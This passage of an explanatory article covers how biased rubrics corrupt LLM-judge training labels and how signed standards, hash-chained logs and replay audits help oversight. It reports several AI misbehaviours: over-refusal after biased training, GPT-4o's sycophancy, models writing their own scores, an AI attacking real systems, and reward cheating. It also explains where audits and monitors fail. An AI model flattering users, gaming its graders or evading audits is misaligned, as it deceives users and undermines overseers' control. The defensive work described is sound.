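The consequences last longer when the judge's verdicts become training labels. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of answers per domain under the original rubric, then relabelled them under the biased one. Ding and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

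They tested the trained models on 1,000 new prompts per domain. Each model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two winners. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model with biased labels, for models of about eight billion parameters, with ties counting as half:

| Trained on | Tested on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
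| Target pairs | Target prompts | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark pairs | Benchmark prompts | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target prompts | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark prompts | 39.7% | 23.9% |

Two equally good models would each win about 50% of comparisons, and with 1,000 prompts chance would rarely shift that by more than three percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 is an imperfect judge because it had also rewritten the rubrics, but separate reward models gave similar results on the target prompts. Models trained on the biased labels were often no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

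Most surprisingly, models that learned from the judge's benchmark labels did worse on benchmark prompts, even though the judge had kept its accuracy on the benchmark. Ding and colleagues point out that validation measures agreement on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas training depends on the whole pattern of preferences in the labels.

Suppose two judges each get 70 verdicts right out of 100. The first judge's 30 errors are split evenly, with 15 favouring the shorter answer and 15 the longer, so they mostly cancel out in training. All 30 of the second judge's errors favour the shorter answer. Both are equally accurate, but a model trained by the second judge will learn to be terse.

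In a case study, the model trained for helpfulness under a biased rubric gave one-word answers to questions that needed at least a short explanation. The model trained for harmlessness refused ordinary requests or answered them very briefly.

The gardening company could get the same result from an edit meant to stop the assistant rambling. Suppose an engineer adds the item "Prefers direct answers without background that the customer didn't ask for". The item works well on questions about watering. But when a customer sends a photograph of a berry and asks whether a child can eat it, the judge now scores "No" above an answer that identifies deadly nightshade and tells the parent to call a poisons helpline if the child has already eaten some. Restoring the old rubric would correct the judge, but the company would have to repair the assistant separately.

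### Three defences that helped only partly

Ding and colleagues tried three common ways of making a judge more reliable. The table shows how much target accuracy Qwen3-14B's original rubric lost to the biased one under each defence, in percentage points:

| Target domain | No defence | Calibration examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
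| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

For calibration, the judge received two or four examples of correct verdicts along with the biased rubric, and the table reports the better of the two results. None of the examples came from the target domain, which probably explains why they helped so little. The effect on Gemma-3-27B was larger but inconsistent. Four examples raised its accuracy on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, while two examples lowered it on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

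The vote combined Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. It recovered at most 3.7 points, because all three judges received the same biased rubric.

Adding a second benchmark helped most in three of the four domains. A biased rubric had to keep its accuracy on two benchmarks, which ruled out some of the worst versions. The second benchmark made no difference on RMB, because the worst rubric passed both tests. That rubric raised the judge's accuracy on the second safety benchmark, RewardBench-Safety, from 86.9% to 89.2%.

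The figures for the second benchmark may also be too favourable. Ding and colleagues applied it to rubrics they had already produced with a search that used only the original benchmark. An editor who knew about both could look for wording that satisfied both, so the 4.3-point loss on real-world questions could have been larger.

### Drift from ordinary editing

*When Rubrics Backfire*, a short account of the same work for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, presents the problem as a failure of routine rubric refinement and reports a maximum loss of 27.9%. That figure comes from a deliberate search for harmful wording, so it is a poor estimate of the loss an honest editor would cause.

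Ding and colleagues also ran the same kind of search with the sole aim of raising benchmark accuracy, much as a conscientious team would, which gives a better estimate of the drift from ordinary refinement. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on real-world questions, 0.9 on creative writing and 4.7 on SafeRLHF, and rose by 2.4 on RMB. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell by between 2.0 and 3.8 points in three domains and rose by 8.1 on RMB. Ordinary refinement can therefore cause drift without malice, but in these tests the drift was smaller than in the deliberate search and sometimes improved accuracy.

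Other refinement methods in the study did more damage. Random rewriting, for example, led to a 4.7-point drop on real-world questions. But the researchers chose among those rubrics partly for their low target accuracy, so they don't represent honest editing either.

Other work in the survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that small wording changes matter even when nobody intends harm. Safety judges often changed their verdicts when researchers rephrased a rubric without changing its meaning. In another experiment, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for judges, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. A company that lets a language model tidy its rubrics should therefore test the result as carefully as it would a person's edit, and include a run with no rubric.

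### Reasons for caution about the size of the effect

The 27.9-point loss is unusual, since the median loss over all seven pairs that Ding and colleagues tested is 4.6 points. On the three pairs outside the main four, target accuracy fell by 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The largest and smallest losses came from the same two datasets with their roles reversed. With SafeRLHF as the benchmark, the search found a rubric that lost 27.9 points on RMB, but with RMB as the benchmark, the rubric it found lost only 1.6 points on SafeRLHF. The choice of benchmark can thus make a large difference, and the benchmark scores alone could not have shown which choice was safer.

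The editor in these experiments also had good information about the target, with 1,000 labelled pairs for the search and another 1,000 for choosing among the results. An insider with access to a company's logs and past ratings might have that much, but an outside contractor who sees only the rubric would not.

The trained models were small, with about two or eight billion parameters. For the safety experiments, the researchers started from versions without the usual safety training, so that previously learned refusals would not obscure the effect. A large commercial model with extensive safety training might change less. It would also learn from many other sources of feedback, which these experiments left out.

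Even a loss of four or five points in one domain is worth catching before a training run, and neither of the usual checks, a careful reading or a benchmark score, would reliably catch it.

### An acceptance test for a new rubric

A company can reduce the risk by testing a new rubric on the work the judge will do. It first lists the domains where it will use the rubric. For the gardening company, these might be watering, pests, lawns, vegetables and poisonous plants. It then samples recent questions from each domain, with pairs of answers from the current version of the assistant, because those are the answers the judge will compare.

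Someone other than the editor should choose the test cases, just as someone other than the editor has to approve the change. The editor shouldn't see the cases before the test. Otherwise a dishonest editor could adjust the wording until the rubric passed, and an honest one could do the same by accident, because people normally improve a rubric by revising it to fix the cases in front of them.

The judge then decides every case once with the old rubric and once with the new one, using the same settings and order of answers. The company also repeats the old rubric's run to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Cases where both rubrics lead to the same choice do not affect the difference in accuracy, because both verdicts are right or both are wrong. People therefore need to label only the cases where the verdict changed, and they should do so without knowing which rubric favoured which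 answer.

Suppose the company tests the "direct answers" item on 170 questions about poisonous plants, and 34 verdicts change. The labellers find that 25 changed from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 16 cases, or 9.4 percentage points. If the edit were equally likely to correct or spoil each changed verdict, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The company rejects the edit, and the engineer can use the 25 new errors to work out what to fix.

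Someone should also sort the changed verdicts by answer length, by whether the winning answer is a refusal, and by anything else the edit might plausibly affect, to see whether they lean in one direction. If 17 of the 34 had improved and 17 had worsened, accuracy would be the same as before. But if 30 of the 34 now favoured the shorter answer, training with the new rubric would make a model terse.

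Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful rubric will pass the test. If the test catches a harmful rubric 80% of the time, an editor who submits five such rubrics, each tested on new cases, has a 67% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8⁵). The company should count the submissions for each proposed change and test each new attempt on a larger sample.

### How many cases the test needs

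The sample has to be large enough to reveal a loss that matters. If the company tests the two rubrics on separate sets of cases, a standard formula gives the number needed for each rubric:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the judge's accuracy with the old and new rubrics. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there isn't one, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real (the test's power).

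For the fall on real-world questions, from 0.619 to 0.524, the bracket is 0.485 and the squared difference is 0.0090, which gives about 420 cases per rubric, or about 700 if the power is raised to 95%. For the fall on RMB, from 0.826 to 0.547, the formula gives about 40 cases per rubric. A careful person could label 40 cases in an afternoon, so anyone who had sampled the right domain could have caught the worst result in the study with little work.

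Testing both rubrics on the same cases is more efficient. With separate samples, one rubric may happen to get harder questions, and the test has to allow for that. With shared cases, both rubrics face the same difficulty and it cancels out. The number needed then depends on the share of verdicts that change, c, and the net loss, d:

n = (1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²))² / d²

To detect a loss of 9.5 points, the company needs about 170 cases if 20% of the verdicts change and 260 if 30% change. If the two rubrics' errors are unrelated, about 49% of verdicts change and the company needs roughly 430 cases, which is still about half the total for two separate samples of 420. People have to label only the cases whose verdicts change, which is about 210 of the 430, or 34 of the 170 if 20% change.

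A test that finds no loss doesn't prove that the edit is safe. If 170 cases produce 17 improvements and 17 losses, the measured difference is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points either way. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it could accept, then test enough cases to rule out anything worse. If 20% of verdicts change and the measured difference is zero, ruling out a loss of more than three points would take about 850 cases in that domain, with labels for the 170 whose verdicts change.

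Assuming each label costs a dollar, testing five domains would cost $850, plus about $17 for the judge's 8,500 comparisons. That is too much to spend on every small edit. The company could combine a week's edits into one new version and test that, which would also reveal edits that are harmful only in combination. If the combined version failed, the engineers would have to test its parts separately.

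### Domains that the sample leaves out

The company has to run these calculations for each domain, because an overall average hides a large loss in one of them. Suppose poisonous plants make up 5% of customers' questions, and the judge's accuracy falls by 27.9 points on those questions but stays the same on the rest. Its overall accuracy then falls by only 1.4 points. If overall accuracy started at 70%, the company would need about 17,000 cases per rubric to detect that fall in a mixed sample. It would need only about 40 per rubric if it tested poisonous plants separately and the judge's accuracy on them matched the RMB result.

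A test cannot detect a rubric's effect on a domain it does not cover, however many cases it includes. A test with 100,000 questions about watering would measure the judge's accuracy on watering very precisely, but it would not show whether the new rubric changed verdicts on nightshade. In the RMB experiment, a larger SafeRLHF benchmark would only have measured the two-point improvement more precisely.

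Careful drafting can't guarantee safety in an untested domain either. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible standard of quality is uncorrelated with the list's scores. No rubric can therefore be right for every purpose, though the proof doesn't show how often real domains come close to having no correlation.

Random sampling from the logs will reveal some domains that nobody thought to list. If 1% of questions concern pets eating plants, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and whoever reads the sample can add pets to the list. The sample will probably contain only about three such questions, so the company has to collect more. Until it has enough, it can keep using the old rubric for pets and apply the new one only in the domains it has tested.

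## Recording which standard produced which reward

A company that applies one rubric to questions about pets and another to questions about pests is using two standards at once, and drawing demonstrations at random makes the standard differ on almost every call to the grader. If customers complain in March about advice that the assistant learned to give in January, the company has to find the scores that reinforced that advice and the exact standard used to produce each score.

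*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a fictional bank to show how hard this can be. The bank's chatbot steers a customer to a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. Investigators need the model version, prompt template, settings and approvals that applied on the day, but these are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single tamper-evident record of approvals and technical events, and supplies working code for it.

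### What to record for each score

For the gardening company's judge, one record might look like this, with hashes serving as checksums of the files:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Hash of the weights, or the provider's dated model name | Did a different judge apply the same words? |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 400 tokens of output | Could chance have changed the verdict? |
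| Instructions | Hashes of the rubric and prompt template | Which criteria applied? |
| Demonstrations | Hashes of examples 14, 3, 52, 9 and 41, in that order | What did the examples teach? |
| Selection | Versions of the pool and selection program, and the random seed | Was the draw honest? |
| Sample | Question, answer and training step | Which answer earned the score? |
| Result | The judge's full reply and the score | Does the score match the reply? |
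| Requester | Account of the training job | Who asked for the score? |
| Approval | Number of the signed approval | Who allowed this standard? |

Each record also needs a time and a serial number. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting results from AI judges, lists many of the same details about the model and prompt, but one card can't describe a standard that changes between calls. One of those details is the date of access, which matters when a provider hosts the judge, because the customer can't hash weights it doesn't have.

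An incomplete record can miss large changes. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, recorded a hash for each of six components of an AI application, such as its system prompt and tools, then tampered with one component at a time. Comparing hashes revealed every change. But it missed an increase in temperature from 0 to 0.7, which changed 33% of outputs, because temperature wasn't one of the six components. An instruction hidden in the chat template, the fixed text that formats a conversation for the model, changed 78% of outputs and also went undetected. The safest practice is to hash the whole assembled input and all the settings, as well as the separate parts.

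Inspecting outputs was a poor substitute for keeping records. GPT-5-nano, judging quality, accepted 94.1% of outputs from the tampered systems, while simple rules accepted 88.6%. Part of that gap reflects GPT-5-nano's leniency, since it also accepted slightly more outputs from the untouched system than the rules did. Even when Su and colleagues asked it to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of outputs from the untouched system and 52.6% from the one with an altered prompt.

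### When a version number is enough

Many teams record only the rubric's version number. If the judge also receives five examples drawn from a pool of 60, "rubric 14" could refer to about 655 million different inputs, counting the order of the examples. Adding the pool's version identifies the 60 examples but not the five that the judge received.

With the seed, the number that starts the random draw, the company can repeat the draw only if the selection program works exactly as it did before. An update to the software that generates random numbers can make the same seed pick different examples, so the company should record the examples themselves and use the seed to check that the draw was honest.

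That check works only if nobody can choose the seed. In the pool with ten poisoned examples out of 200, about one draw in 1,155 contains three or more of them. Someone who could choose the seed could find such a draw by having a computer try different seeds, which would take less than a second on average. To prevent this, the program can calculate each seed from the call's serial number and a random value that nobody knows until the approvers have signed the pool.

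Most teams would do better to freeze the examples. They can choose five before scoring begins, put them in the same file as the rubric, template and settings, and leave that file unchanged until the next approval. The file's version number then identifies the whole standard, and an approver can read every example the judge will use.

A bad example in the frozen set affects every call, not just some. But an approver is more likely to catch it, because reading five examples closely is much easier than reading 200. If the judge needs examples on the topic it is grading, the company can freeze one set for watering, another for pests and so on, and record which set each call used.

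### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a fixed-length string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter changes the whole result, and no one knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same hash.

The hash function works on exact characters, so an extra space or a different order of fields also changes the hash. The company therefore has to settle the format of its records before it starts. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes a hashed record of reinforcement learning runs. Liu had to redefine which part of each record the hash covered after the first design failed.

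A large grader's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) speeds up the hashing of large training states by splitting them into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on graphics processors, and then hashing the list of chunk hashes. A grader's owner could hash the weights this way once, when a server loads them, and reuse the hash for every call.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. A matching hash doesn't, because anyone can compute a hash. Each approver has a secret private key and a public key that everyone can see. The approver's device computes the hash of the new standard and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the hash. The check fails if somebody later changes even a comma in the rubric. Approvers should keep their private keys on separate hardware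 devices, so that a thief who steals a password still can't sign.

### Three scores in a chain

A hash chain protects the order and content of the records. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses one for a ledger of training steps:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the two texts before hashing them, so each hash depends on the one before. Suppose the gardening company's log has three entries, each containing the hashes of its demonstrations. The chain's hashes here are invented and cut to four characters:

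| Entry | Contents | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief basil answer; examples 14, 3, 52, 9, 41; score 9 | 7c1e | b08d |
| 2 | Thorough basil answer; examples 27, 8, 33, 60, 5; score 4 | 52fa | e9d3 |
| 3 | Answer about tomato blight; examples 11, 46, 2, 19, 38; score 7 | d46b | 13a7 |

An insider flipped the label on example 3 before the first call and now wants to hide the change. The insider edits entry 1 to show the example with its original label. Entry 1 now produces the hash b08d, but the log still holds 7c1e, so the edit is visible. If the insider replaces 7c1e with b08d, entry 2 no longer matches its own hash, which was computed from its contents and 7c1e. The insider has to recalculate all three hashes, which changes the last one from d46b to 13a7.

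An administrator who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every entry after it. Recalculating ten million entries takes minutes, and the finished chain is consistent. The edit is detectable only if somebody outside the administrator's control has kept a copy of d46b.

### Witnesses and Merkle trees

The keeper of this copy is called a witness, and could be an outside auditor, another company or a public log. The witness needs only the latest hash, which takes up 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the records. If xAI had published a hash of each prompt it deployed, outsiders could also have noticed that its public copy of Grok's prompt lacked a line that was in use.

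The administrator can still rewrite any record added since the last hash was sent to the witnesses. At 500 scores a minute, sending a hash every hour leaves up to 30,000 records exposed, while sending one every five minutes leaves up to 2,500. A dishonest administrator might also keep two logs and send each witness a different hash, so the witnesses should compare the hashes they receive.

An auditor checking one entry in a chain against the witness's hash must also process every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains. This hash is called the root, and the witness keeps it.

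An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree. In a tree of four entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of entry 4's hash and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with entry 4's hash, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and compares the final hash with the root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for an entry in a tree of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The company can prove which standard produced one customer's score without showing the auditor anyone else's conversation.

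Certificate Transparency uses the same structure to monitor the certificates that prove a website's identity. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject a certificate that comes without signed promises from log operators to include it. A website's owner can check the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested. The logs can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

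An inclusion proof can't reveal a score that never entered the log. The training program should therefore accept a score only if it has the grader's signature and a receipt from the log. This rule would also have blocked the trick IBM Research described, where models wrote their own scores into a file.

### A grader that refuses unsigned standards

A log helps the company find a bad standard afterwards. With signatures, the server that runs the judge can also reject an unapproved standard before it produces a score:

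1. The release program writes a manifest, which lists the hash of every part of the standard, a version number and an expiry date.
2. The approvers sign the manifest.
3. The server checks the signatures against its list of approvers' public keys, and confirms that they belong to the required people and that none of them proposed the change.
4. It checks that the manifest hasn't expired, and that the version is either the newest or on a signed list of earlier versions that staff may restore.
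5. It hashes the weights, rubric, template and other files it has loaded and compares them with the manifest.
6. On each call, it checks that every demonstration belongs to the approved pool and that no account supplied more than two.
7. It grades the answer, signs the score and adds the record to the log.

If any check fails, the server should return an error and no score. A score of zero would train the model away from the answer as if it had been judged bad. The training program should skip that prompt and alert someone.

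The weak point is the server, because anyone who controls it can delete the checks or add their own public key to the list.

### Existing tools for provenance

Software companies already use signed records to show where a program came from. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes several of these tools. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a record of how a build system produced a file, along with levels of increasing protection. With in-toto, a project's owner specifies who may carry out each step and in what order, and each party signs a statement about the files it received and produced. For a rubric, the steps could be proposal, testing, approval and release. A verifier would notice if somebody released a rubric without testing it.

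The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s Model Signing project signs model files, which is useful for a grader's weights. Sigstore issues signing credentials and records signatures in a public log. Spoczynski and colleagues combined several such tools to track a model from data preparation to deployment, and tried the result on two fine-tuning jobs. One trained a reranker, which scores search results and so resembles a grader.

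These tools can cover the weights, the rubric and the pool of examples. But they mostly record how a file was created, not which five examples the judge received in a particular call, so the company still has to keep its own record of each score.

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has two relevant controls. AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs from unauthorized access, changes and deletion. AU-9(2) adds a separate system for the logs, and AU-9(3) adds cryptographic protection. AU-10 requires evidence, such as a signature, that a particular person or process performed an action. Only the baseline for high-impact systems includes AU-9(2), AU-9(3) and AU-10, so an owner who wants them from a supplier should ask for them by number.

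It isn't clear how much of this the leading AI companies do. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data. Its author suspects that frontier companies instead rely on audits of the finished model and don't reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model with another, but this is one researcher's guess in what Forethought calls a rough note.

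### Attested evaluation

Secure hardware offers some protection against a dishonest server. A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there. The outsider sends a nonce, a number used only once. The processor hashes the code and configuration loaded into the environment, adds the nonce and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The nonce prevents the server from reusing an old signed result.

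In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks in such an environment. The model's provider and the auditor each load encrypted files, so neither sees the other's. The environment then signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, and publishes it in a transparency log. A grader could produce a similar statement for each score or batch.

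The prototype generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, so a 200-token verdict would take nearly two minutes. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the increase came from using ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the graphics processor even without the secure environment. The secure environment roughly doubled that.

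Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that runs on suitable graphics processors to cost as little as five times the normal price. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work on fine-tuning in secure environments that added less than 10%. Until similar figures are achieved for judges, a company could use attestation only for its scheduled reference runs and a random sample of training scores.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of hardware. The proofs let a checker confirm that training steps used an agreed dataset and policy without seeing the private data.

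### What auditors do with the log

The quickest check is to look for standards used without a valid approval. An auditor lists every distinct standard in the log with the times of its first and last use, and compares the list with the signed approvals. The auditor looks for any standard that was never approved, was used before its approval, or was used after its approval expired. Even a company that changes its standard every working day has only about 250 to check in a year.

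A person needs to look into a hash mismatch. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning, the hash no longer matched, but the system made exactly the same decisions.

The second check is to replay a sample of scores. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a procedure for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company hashes each training step and seals the full record. A random draw then selects the steps the auditor will repeat. The record must be sealed first, because a company that knew the sample in advance could clean up those records and leave the rest.

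In one test, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step training run. The auditor sampled ten steps and accepted the first seven it checked. It then rejected step 35, where the size of the weight update was zero in the record but 0.085 in the replay.

Small samples often miss rare faults. By Xia and colleagues' formula, a random sample of ten steps from 200 has a 5% chance of including the bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there are ten. If 0.1% of the gardening company's scores came from an altered standard, replaying 300 random scores would have a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and replaying 3,000 would have a 95% chance.

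Part of every audit sample should be purely random, because concentrating on unusual records doesn't always save time. Xia and colleagues found that it cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the fault was a changed learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the faulty steps looked ordinary. They also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

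The third check is to run the reference set on a schedule, perhaps nightly, with enough cases in each domain. This can reveal changes that the company's own hashes would miss, such as a provider altering a hosted judge without changing its name. The company should mix the reference cases with ordinary calls so that nobody can treat them differently.

### Replaying a judge that varies

A judge may give different verdicts on the same input. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem in training by forcing the calculations to run in a fixed order, and they reproduced all 2,100 steps in one set of tests exactly. The auditor needed the same type of processor and the same software. For a model with seven billion parameters, the full recording system added between 13% and 50% to training time. Nearly all of that came from the fixed order, and hashing and storing the records added less than 1%. A customer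 of a hosted judge usually can't require a fixed order or matching processors and software.

The auditor can replay a grading decision in two steps, first rebuilding the judge's input and then rerunning the judge on it. Rebuilding the input involves no randomness once the auditor has the rubric, template, examples and sample from the log, so the result must match the logged hash exactly. This step establishes which text the judge should have received. Rerunning the judge on that text can still produce a different verdict.

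To check the verdict, the auditor can run the judge 20 times on the same input. If the log records a win for the brief answer and that answer wins 19 of the 20 replays, the record is credible. If it never wins, someone should investigate. An 11 to 9 split is inconclusive, so the auditor also needs to check many verdicts together. If rerunning the judge normally changes 5% of verdicts, about 15 should differ in a replay of 300, and chance would produce 25 or more differences only about 1% of the time.

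Replay becomes impossible once a provider shuts down the judge model, so the company should audit a run before that date.

### What a valid log can't prove

Liu points out that re-running recorded steps can't show that the recorder was honest. Xia and colleagues note that sealing a record prevents later edits but doesn't make the original entries true. Signed scores, attestation and random replay make false entries harder to write and easier to find, but don't rule them out.

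Even an accurate and complete log proves only which standard the grader used, not whether the standard was right. The greenfly item that rewarded customers for pulling up their plants had two approvals and had passed its tests. Every score it produced would have had a valid signature, a matching hash and an inclusion proof. The company could have used the log to find those scores on Monday morning, but not to detect the faulty standard on Friday.

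### Storage, privacy and access

Complete logs take up a lot of space but cost little to store. Suppose each record contains 2 kilobytes for the rubric and template, 10 for five examples, 2 for the question and answer, and 1 for everything else. Ten million scores at 15 kilobytes each need 150 gigabytes, which costs $3 a month at an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte. If the company stores each rubric and example once and refers to it by hash, each record shrinks to about 3 kilobytes and the monthly cost falls to 60 cents. By comparison, grading the ten million answers would cost $20,000 at the rate assumed earlier. Even if each sample were a 400-kilobyte transcript of an AI agent's work, storage would cost about $80 a month, though video would cost far more.

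Privacy is a harder problem, since customers may mention their names, addresses or illnesses. The company can keep the text in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the log. Someone could still guess a short message, hash the guess and look for a match, so Xia and colleagues add a salt, a random value, before hashing. If a customer asks for a conversation to be deleted, the company deletes the text and the salt. The chain remains valid, but nobody can replay that score.

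The trained model shouldn't have access to the log. An AI agent that found the reference cases or the audit schedule could learn which answers the company checks. Schnabl and colleagues similarly keep their test data secret from the model's provider to prevent cheating.

The log could also end up in a model's training data by accident if the company later trained on its internal files. The company should store the log where training jobs can't read it, and include a unique nonsense phrase that staff can search for in new training data to detect leaks. The trained model wrote many of the answers in the log, and one of them might contain text that a language model auditing the log would follow as an instruction.

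### Logging duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record details such as the time of each use and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention rubrics or demonstrations.

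The duty hasn't started yet. After amendments in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to explain these rules had appeared, and it covers quality management.

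Most graders used in training probably fall outside Article 12. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and Apollo Research reads this as covering post-training, the stage where graders are mostly used. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also describes development before release as exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company keeps training a model on customer feedback after release.

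*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are inadequate for AI systems that make or support high-risk decisions, because they omit how people delegated tasks and exercised oversight. If a grader is such a system, the requester and approval fields in its record would supply part of that information. Article 12's logging requirement does not apply to the gardening company's judge while it only trains an assistant, but it probably would from December 2027 if the company adapted the judge to rank job applicants in the EU.

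## Undoing a bad change after models have trained on it

Restoring a rubric's old wording corrects the grader but not the models that have already learned from its scores. By then, those models' outputs may also be in other models' training data. Repairing the affected models takes much longer than restoring the wording and may not fully succeed. This can happen even when everyone has followed the rules, as it did at OpenAI in 2025.

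### An approved update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

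OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.6 lower than a frank one, and users' votes score it 1.0 higher. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the flattering answer's lead is

(0.7 × −0.6) + (0.3 × 1.0) = −0.12

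so training favours frankness. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the lead becomes +0.04 and training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

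By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours, and free users got the old version first, according to The Decoder (2025).

In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account reports a test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the votes.

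OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain known limitations when it announced small updates.

Separate approvers and signed standards would not have stopped this update, because the people entitled to approve it did. OpenAI could reverse the update within a week because it had kept the previous model and could put it back into service.

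Anthropic has described a similar decision about Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version with tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In September 2026, after the model had attacked real computer systems during a security test, Anthropic said that leaving out those tasks had been a mistake. The evidence had conflicted in the opposite way at OpenAI, where the numbers looked good but some testers had doubts. A release process that always followed the test scores, or always followed the testers, would have missed one of these two mistakes.

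### Finding everything the bad scores reached

Once a company suspects that a grading standard is faulty, it can work through the following steps:

1. Freeze the standard. Restore the last sound version, block all other edits, and keep a copy of the faulty version for comparison.
2. Date the change. Use the log to find the first and last scores that the faulty standard produced. The approval date isn't enough, because a training job may have picked up the change hours later.
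3. List every score produced between those two points under the faulty standard.
4. Trace what used those scores. This includes models, saved checkpoints, datasets that contain those models' answers, and any models trained on those datasets.
5. Choose a repair for each item on the list.

A freeze can be disruptive. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments (the simulated tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it readmitted the flagged environments only after repair. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed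 correct warnings from its automated monitors, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

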